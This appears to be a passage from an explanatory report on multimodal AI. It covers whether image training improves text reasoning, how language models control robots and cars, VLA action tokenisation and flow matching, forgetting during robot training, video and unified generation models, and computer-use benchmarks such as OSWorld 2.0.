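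Tong and colleagues think the captions caused the harm, because people write captions differently from ordinary prose. Sources with less typical captions did more harm. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), which used small amounts of training data, also trained models on the altered text without images. It found signs that the change in text caused a major part of the harm.

Wu and colleagues kept the text at 250 billion tokens and added as many as 75 billion tokens of multimodal data. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks barely changed, but larger models got better at questions about mazes and maps described entirely in words. The images came with extra text, though, which could have caused the improvement.

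A later study by the same team, *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), removed that ambiguity by training pairs of models on identical text in the same order. One model in each pair received the images, and the other received blank padding in their place. The table gives the largest pair's results, all on text-only tests. Each model in that pair uses 3 billion parameters at a time.

| Test (score out of 100) | Trained with images | Trained with blanks |
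|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 general text benchmarks | 46.3 | 45.8 |
| Short programming problems (MBPP+) | 54.2 | 52.1 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 52.4 | 53.8 |
| Varied reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 40.8 | 45.0 |
| Social common sense (SIQA) | 63.0 | 58.7 |
| Average of six groups of spatial tests | 44.3 | 39.9 |

Images made almost no difference to the general average. Scores rose on some individual tests and fell on others, and some of these differences may be noise, since each figure comes from a single training run. The clearest gain is 4.4 points on spatial tests, such as following a route or planning how to stack blocks.

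Images probably do help with some spatial reasoning in words, but the 4.4-point gain is an imprecise estimate of how much. In the five smaller pairs, in order of size, the gains were 0.3, 3.6, 0.0, 1.2 and 1.2 points. In the largest pair, the gain was only 2.4 points at the second-to-last checkpoint. Scores also varied a great deal by chance. For example, the blank-trained model went from 5.9 to 21.0 per cent on block stacking between its last two checkpoints.

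The block-stacking answers suggest that the model trained with images was better at representing the finished arrangement than at checking whether each move was possible. On one problem, which asked for a tower of ten blocks, it gave all 18 moves in a correct order, while the other model made six legal moves and stopped. Across all problems, the model trained with images left far fewer legal plans unfinished (523 against 1,121) but broke the rules more often (882 against 427), for example by trying to pick up a block with another on top.

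### The computing cost of visual training

A model with a fixed budget has to give up some text training to learn from images. For a model that sees *r* multimodal tokens for every text token, the earlier study by Wu and colleagues estimates that matching a text-only model's ability to predict text takes

(1 + *r*) × Γ

times as much computation. Γ is the amount of computation spent on text, relative to the text-only model. If the multimodal data taught nothing useful about text, Γ would be 1. At *r* = 0.3 it was about 0.90, so the total was 1.3 × 0.90 ≈ 1.17, or 17 per cent more computation. At *r* = 0.1 the extra cost was about 5 per cent.

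A Γ below 1 means that the multimodal data had some of the same effect as ordinary text. That effect probably came from the words in the data, because replacing the images with blanks in the later study changed the text-only loss by no more than about 0.1 per cent.

Larger models may need more visual data relative to text. Tong and colleagues estimated that the ideal amount of training data grows with the number of parameters *N* as roughly *N*^1.13 for language and *N*^1.70 for vision, so the ratio of visual data to text grows as about *N*^0.57. A model 100 times larger would need about 14 times as much visual data relative to text. Dividing the network into many experts narrowed the gap between vision and language.

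These figures come from small training runs, and the vision figures measure only how well a model generates images. When Wu and colleagues measured how well a model predicts the text that accompanies images, the ideal balance between model size and data was close to the one for ordinary text. Understanding images may therefore need less data than generating them.

### Ordinary video and navigation recordings

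Tong and colleagues also ran a test relevant to the value of a car fleet's data. They used camera recordings from moving robots. The model received four frames and a movement, such as going forward or turning, and had to predict what the camera would record next. They then used the model to plan routes towards a place shown in a photograph.

Doubling the robot recordings from 50 to 100 billion tokens improved the routes moderately, but adding 50 billion tokens of ordinary video instead improved them more. In another experiment, with a fixed total of 200 billion training tokens, the model did almost as well when robot recordings were 1 per cent of the data as when they were a much larger share.

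This counts against the idea that general models need large amounts of driving data to learn how scenes change. Most of the ability came from general training, and a few recordings with known movements were enough to adapt the model. Driving in traffic may require more of these recordings, because cars move faster than these robots and driving involves predicting what other drivers will do. The experiment tested only navigation, so it doesn't show whether driving recordings would help a robot use its hands.

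### Text-only and multimodal models of similar strength

A model that takes only text can score close to one that also accepts images on mathematics and science tests, though finished models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the extra input. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, takes only text, while OpenAI's o1 also accepts images. By DeepSeek's figures, R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition and o1 scored 79.2, while on graduate-level science questions R1 scored 71.5 and o1 scored 75.7.

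In December 2025 DeepSeek reported that V3.2-Speciale, another text-only model, had scored 35 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, the same score as Gemini, which is also trained on images, sound and video. The text-only model gpt-oss-120b also achieved gold-level results in programming.

A model can evidently do written mathematics and programming at a very high level without having been trained on images. Some developers of text-only models are adding vision anyway. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2 as a text-only model in 2025, and its successor K2.5, from January 2026, accepts images. Adding vision makes commercial sense even if it doesn't improve reasoning, because customers want help with screenshots, charts and scanned documents.

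### Why models still misread pictures

Models that accept images can still fail at visual tasks that children find easy. BabyVision, a benchmark from January 2026, tests basic skills such as following one line through a tangle and spotting small differences between shapes. The best model, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7 per cent, while adults averaged 94.1. Newer models may do much better, since the best scores on other tests have risen quickly this year.

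Sometimes a model fails because its input lacks the information it needs. The MMVP benchmark (2024) is built from pairs of photographs that look clearly different to a person but get nearly the same embedding from a popular vision encoder. One might show a dog facing left and the other the same dog facing right. If the embeddings are almost identical, the language model has very little information to tell the photographs apart. GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading vision model at the time, answered 38.7 per cent of these paired questions correctly, while people answered 95.7 per cent.

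In other cases the model receives the information but fails to use it. VLMs are Blind, one of the general visual tests that Xiaomi used, includes questions such as whether two circles overlap. The paper trained very simple classifiers on the vision encoders' output and found that it contained enough information to answer, but the language models hadn't turned it into correct answers. Vision laziness would produce the same kind of failure.

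Researchers can separate the two causes by giving a model the same problem as a picture and as an accurate description. SpatialEval (2024), the source of the maze and map questions that Wu and colleagues used, did this and found that vision-language models often did worse with pictures than comparable language models did with text alone. The vision-language models also relied less on the picture when the text contained enough clues. The text already contained what the model needed for those problems, so a lack of visual input couldn't explain the errors.

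Some failures also remain when the task involves no images. In *More Than Seeing*, the largest models found a written route between rooms only about 12 per cent of the time, whether or not their training included images. Wu and colleagues also read the explanations behind 27 spatial answers that they had scored as correct, and only 13 were consistent throughout. One model lost track of its position on a grid but still named the right object.

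A better encoder or an additional sensor, such as lidar, can supply missing input, but it won't help a model that doesn't use the new data or can't keep track of positions. Training on images from the start may make a model more likely to use the new data, but the results so far suggest it helps only a little with tracking positions.

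## Whether more kinds of output make a model more general

A new kind of output, like a new kind of input, lets a model do more kinds of tasks without necessarily improving its reasoning. A chess program with a robot arm can move its own pieces, but the arm doesn't make it better at chess. Learning to produce movements or pictures might also improve a model's reasoning, if the training taught it something it could use in other tasks, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

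### What a model can do with text

A model that outputs only text can do many kinds of tasks because other programs can act on the text. A language model that can't draw can write a program that draws, and one that gets long multiplications wrong can write code to do them. In a *tool call*, the model writes a program's name and inputs, and other software runs the program and returns the result as text. A text-only model can also count as general-purpose under the European Commission's output-based test.

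A model's text output can even be used to move a robot. In August 2025, Ilie, Freeman and Troy of Anthropic had two teams of colleagues with no expertise in robotics program a robot dog. The team helped by Claude Opus 4.1, the company's best model at the time, did much better than the team without it, but the model couldn't do the tasks alone because it got stuck on connecting to the robot.

Language models have since become much better at this. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a test from November 2026 in which nine models controlled a simulated humanoid by writing code, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving any packages. But none put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they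 got only five dishes into the rack. So, at least in simulation, general models already do best at the part of a humanoid's work that most resembles driving.

### Speed, continuous control and physical feedback

Text works less well when a machine has to react quickly. According to Physical Intelligence, one robot model that writes its movements as tokens takes about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement. A car at 25 miles an hour travels more than eight metres in that time, so the plan would not account for a child who stepped off the kerb after the model received its last image. The largest models are even slower. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra pauses for seconds between moves and is too large to run on board. 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that when someone had the model control a walking robot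 directly, at 50 commands a second, the robot ran for only five seconds because the model couldn't keep up.

A second limit is that steering has to change smoothly, while text comes in separate pieces. Azevedo and colleagues trained a driving model that writes one position for each second of the planned path. At 25 miles an hour, those positions are 11 metres apart. On a bend with a radius of 20 metres, a car that drove straight from one to the next would cut the corner by almost 80 centimetres. Ordinary software therefore fits a smooth curve through the points. The curve removes most of the error on a steady bend, but it can't include a quick swerve between two points, because the model wrote no positions there.

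Physical feedback is harder to put into text. When a car brakes on a wet road and a wheel starts to lock, the anti-lock system detects the change in its speed and briefly releases the brake, many times a second. A language model that wrote "brake firmly" would be making the right decision but couldn't make these adjustments. Robots have the same difficulty with contact. 虎嗅网 reports that Astra, controlling a cheap robot arm, put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The arm can drop the block from roughly the right position, but to fit the puzzle piece it has to adjust as the edges touch.

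Some of these failures come from the connection between model and machine rather than from the model. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright using real robot arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts, in a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then let the same model adjust the arms' speed and send several commands without waiting for another response each time. It succeeded in all ten, in a median of four minutes.

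The choice of output can also hide a model's ability. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested Astra on a two-armed robot for Toloka, an AI data company. When Astra could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded 25 per cent of the time on a simple test. When it controlled the arms more directly from camera images, it succeeded 90 per cent of the time on a harder test, where a conventional control program reached 30 per cent. This is a company's own test, but the contrast is large. Astra's reasoning ability was the same in both tests, but the more direct control let it use more of that ability.

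### How a model turns a steering angle into a token

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, outputs movements directly instead of writing code for another program. RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, did this by dividing the range of each movement into 256 equal bins and giving each bin its own token. The model could then predict a movement the same way it predicted the next word.

Suppose a car's front wheels can turn from −30 to +30 degrees, and the driver in a training recording turned them to 4 degrees. With 256 bins numbered from 0, the bin for an angle *s* is the whole-number part of

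256 × (*s* + 30) ÷ 60.

For 4 degrees this gives 145.07, so the training example contains token 145. When the trained model outputs token 145, software converts it back to the middle of the bin, 4.10 degrees. If nothing corrected this rounding error of a tenth of a degree, a car with 2.8 metres between its axles would be about 13 centimetres off its path after 20 metres. A stack that updates its steering several times a second would correct it long before then, but a robot threading a needle has less room for error.

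Bins also discard the order of the numbers. The training algorithm treats the tokens only as labels, so predicting 144 when the correct token is 145 counts as no closer than predicting 20. The model has to learn from examples that neighbouring tokens mean similar angles.

The number of tokens also grows quickly. A car that needs steering and acceleration commands ten times a second uses 20 tokens for one second of driving. A robot with 14 joints and 50 commands a second uses 700. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) reduce this number with FAST, a compression method that describes a movement as a mixture of slow and fast waves, much as some image formats compress a photograph. The model that uses FAST still needs 750 milliseconds for a second of movement.

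### How a model generates a continuous path

Many newer VLAs avoid bins by adding an *action expert*, a smaller part of the network that outputs ordinary numbers. Driess and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence use a method called flow matching, in which the action expert starts with random numbers and adjusts them in a few steps until they form a plausible movement.

To train it, the researchers mix a recorded movement *a* with random noise *ω*:

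mixture = *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ω*,

where *τ* runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network receives the mixture, along with what the model has extracted from the camera images and the instruction, and learns to predict *ω* − *a*, the difference between the noise and the movement.

If the recorded steering angle is again 4 degrees and the random starting value is −12, the mixture at *τ* = 0.25 is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × (−12) = −8, and the difference the network should predict is −16. Three-quarters of the noise remains, so subtracting 0.75 × (−16) from −8 gives 4, the recorded angle. On a real road no recorded angle is available, and several angles may be reasonable, so the network removes the noise in several small steps and makes a new prediction after each. It does this for every number in the movement at once, so the result is a whole path.

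Driess and colleagues report that π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model with an action expert, makes 10 control decisions a second, compared with 1.3 for the model that writes tokens. At 25 miles an hour, a car would travel 1.1 metres between decisions at the faster rate and 8.6 metres at the slower one. EMMA, which writes positions as text, uses the slower kind of method.

### What models lose when they learn to move

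Robot training can make a model forget earlier abilities, just as driving training can. *TwinBrainVLA*, a January 2026 study, trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL only on recordings of robots. The model's score on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if a given object is in a picture, fell from 88.87 to 0.04 per cent.

As with the driving models that did badly on questions about traffic, part of that fall probably reflects answers in the wrong form, since guessing would get about half of POPE's yes-or-no questions right. But the damage can go beyond the form of the answers. *VLA-GSE* (2026) describes earlier research that found severe forgetting in the image-processing parts of OpenVLA, an open robot model.

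The losses can also affect the robot's work. Driess and colleagues told a robot running π0 to put a spoon in a bin, and it picked up a piece of rubbish instead. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) attributes such mistakes to a shortcut in training. If the scene alone usually reveals what the robot did next, the model can learn to predict actions from the images and ignore the words. Similarly, if nearly every recording at a certain kind of junction shows the car going straight on, a driving model may go straight on even when the route command is "turn left".

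Driess and colleagues blame part of the problem on the new action expert. Its parameters start random, so its early errors are large and uninformative. Training normally passes those errors back through the whole network, which also changes the parameters that hold the model's knowledge of language and images.

### Ways to preserve a model's earlier knowledge

Freezing the original model and training only the action expert failed as a remedy in the experiments by Driess and colleagues. It scored 0 per cent because a model that has never learned from robot data doesn't represent a scene in enough detail to control a robot. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) cites other research that keeps the original model frozen, but it describes this as limiting how well the model can adapt to physical control.

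Physical Intelligence's alternative, called *knowledge insulation*, trains the language part of the model to predict movements as FAST tokens while training the action expert to generate the same movements as continuous numbers. The action expert can use what the language part has computed, but training doesn't pass the expert's errors back to the language part, so the language part learns about movement without the disruption. Only the action expert generates movements when the robot is operating, so the robot doesn't have to wait for tokens.

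The method clearly speeds up training, because π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar level at clearing a table, though each step of the new method takes about 20 per cent more computation. The improvement in finished performance is less certain. On a public set of tabletop tasks, the new model scored 0.55, π0 scored 0.49 and the token-writing model scored 0.45, each with a margin of error of 0.09. On a set of long simulated tasks, the new model scored 85.8 per cent, against 94.5 for a rival method. Driess and colleagues acknowledge that the new model still sometimes ignores instructions.

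Researchers can also *co-train* a model by mixing ordinary images and text into the robot data. Driess and colleagues found this particularly important when a robot had to pick out objects that were not in its training data. *TwinBrainVLA*, however, found that even an equal mixture of robot data and questions about images did not prevent the loss of general visual understanding. The two results may be compatible, because Driess and colleagues measured what robots did and *TwinBrainVLA* measured how well models answered questions. A model could keep enough knowledge of words to reach for the right object and still lose the ability to hold a conversation about it. Co-training also makes it harder to adapt a finished VLA to a new job, because it requires the general data as well as recordings of the job.

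*Bring Back Language to Actions* proposes repairing a VLA after training by merging its parameters with those of the original vision-language model, without further training of either. Forgetting also depends on what a model learns next. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) argues that VLAs forget little when they learn new tasks one after another. This is easier than switching from answering questions to moving a robot, because the kind of output stays the same.

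All these remedies try to add new abilities to a model while keeping its old ones. When they succeed, the model can do more kinds of things but reasons about as well as it did before. Driess and colleagues also measured how web data helps robot control, not the reverse. They didn't test whether learning to move an arm makes a model better at any task involving words.

### Solving problems by generating video

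A video generator might reason by showing a problem being worked out. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, and read the answer from the video it produced. If the picture is a maze, for example, the video should show a dot travelling along the corridors to the exit. Each frame continues from the one before, somewhat like the written steps of a language model.

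The video model Veo 3 could outline objects, detect edges, edit images, simulate the use of tools and complete symmetrical patterns, although Google had not explicitly trained it for these tasks. It solved 78 per cent of small mazes within ten attempts each, compared with 14 per cent for Veo 2. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that video models are becoming general models of vision, as language models became general models of language.

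Veo 3 is evidence that one model can handle a wide range of tasks, many of which used to need separate systems. It is weaker evidence of reliable reasoning. When Veo 3 gets ten attempts, someone still has to recognise which video is right, whereas a car has to choose its path on the first attempt. Outsiders also cannot be sure that a task is new to Veo 3, since its training videos may include people solving mazes.

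*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) tested the claim more sceptically. It found that video models handle short, local movements fairly well but struggle with long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic. It concluded that they aren't yet reliable reasoners on their own. It also describes a follow-up with more favourable results, in which video models outlined organs in CT scans and predicted how later scans would look.

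Veo 3 doesn't produce text, so none of this tests whether learning to generate video improves a model's text answers. Testing that would require a model that generates both video and text.

### Models that both understand and generate images

Researchers call a model *unified* if it can both answer questions about images and create them. It seems plausible that each skill would help the other, because someone who can draw a bicycle accurately must know how its parts fit together.

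The broadest comparison counts against this. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) tested more than 30 models and compared each unified model with the vision-language model it was built from. The unified models generally did worse on standard tests of understanding, though the paper reports improvements on some kinds of task. Generating images may not have caused the decline, because the extra training could have made the models forget some of what they had learned. The loss can be avoided. *Let Vision-Language Models Generate Images through Their Representations* (2026) presents a model that gained image generation and kept 99.8 per cent of its earlier score for understanding, although its understanding didn't improve.

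What a model learns to generate seems to matter. *Generation Enhances Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models via Multi-Representation Generation* (2026) found that training models to reconstruct the original image didn't improve their understanding, but training them to generate other pictures of the same scene did. These included depth maps, which show how far away everything is, and segmentation maps, which mark where each object begins and ends. To produce a depth map of a street, a model has to work out whether the cyclist is in front of the van, and it can use the same information to answer a question about them. Azevedo and colleagues' vehicle-mapping exercise, which helped their driving model when training data came from only one set of cameras, works on a similar principle.

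The design of the network also affects the result. In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), one model used the same parameters for understanding and image generation. Learning both together improved its understanding but made its images worse. In a second model, which had separate parameters for different modalities, learning both together made understanding worse and improved the images. So learning to generate images can improve understanding, but with the wrong training target or network design it has no effect or makes understanding worse.

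### Using a computer through its screen

Of the new kinds of output, mouse and keyboard control probably adds the most tasks a model can do for the least training in physical skills. A model that receives screenshots and outputs clicks and keystrokes can in principle use any program a person can, including old ones without an API.

Models have quickly become better at using computers. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that people completed 72.36 per cent of the 369 mostly short tasks in the original OSWorld test, while the best model completed 12.24 per cent. By July 2026 the leading models exceeded 85 per cent on a revised version of the test.

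*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaces these with 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the model submits an expenses claim. It has to read a guide to the company's rules, find the right amount among messy receipts, check it against emails and a bank account, find an employee number in an old report, and adjust the claim when a new email arrives halfway through.

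These tasks have about 27 checkpoints each on average, and Epoch AI describes two ways to score them. Full (or binary) scoring counts a task only if the model passes every checkpoint, while partial scoring gives the average share of checkpoints passed. A model that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would get 96 per cent under partial scoring and zero under full scoring. Zero is arguably the fairer score for an expenses claim with the wrong bank account number.

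The results below come from a leaderboard by Snorkel AI, which helped develop the test; the tracking site Steel.dev; and *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a paper by the developers of that computer-use model.

| Model | Full score (%) | Partial score (%) | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, better run | 44.3 | 77.7 | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7 | 77.9 | Steel.dev; Anthropic's own run, with modified tasks and grading |
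| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3 | 69.6 | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, another run | 31.4 | 68.3 | Snorkel AI |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2 | 53.3 | *Qwen-CUA*; developers' own run |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6 | Steel.dev; OpenAI's own run, on a subset |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 69.2 | Steel.dev; Google's own run, on a subset |

Small differences in this table mean little. The two Opus 5 runs, both at maximum effort, are 13 points apart on full scoring, and Snorkel AI doesn't explain why. Steel.dev warns that the test's two releases differ in their tasks and grading. The subset excludes tasks that need online services, leaving 82 of the 108, according to *RSIAgent* (2026). The rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is more convincing because it appears in both runs.

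The gap between full and partial scores also shows that Opus 5's failures are concentrated in certain tasks, where one early mistake probably spoils many later steps. The model completes between 31 and 44 per cent of tasks. If it had a 77.7 per cent chance of passing each checkpoint, independently of the others, it would complete a 27-checkpoint task only about once in a thousand attempts.

Most of these mistakes have causes other than poor clicking. *OSWorld 2.0* found that earlier leading models handled basic clicking well but forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user, and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors. Better clicking would still help somewhat. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) graded models on more than 2,800 intermediate goals and identified click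 mistakes as one of the recurring failures.

Models often work without the mouse. GPT-5.5 spent 78 per cent of its effort on code, files and direct commands to programs, which are all forms of text. Opus 4.7 divided its effort evenly between text and the visible interface, and kept better track of information that appeared only on the screen. The mouse and screen therefore add something to what text can do, but less than one might expect from watching a person work.

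Speed is a smaller obstacle in these computer tasks than in driving. OpenAI reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of its response times, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is fine for an expenses claim, since a form doesn't usually change while the model is working. Only six of the 108 tasks have a display that keeps moving, such as a booking page with a drifting pop-up window.

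A general model that can control a computer could play a small part in driving by doing the work of Waymo's remote staff. If it can read a screen and use a mouse, it can produce the outputs that job requires without being trained to produce steering angles. To do the job safely, it would have to judge the scene well and answer before the car blocked the junction.
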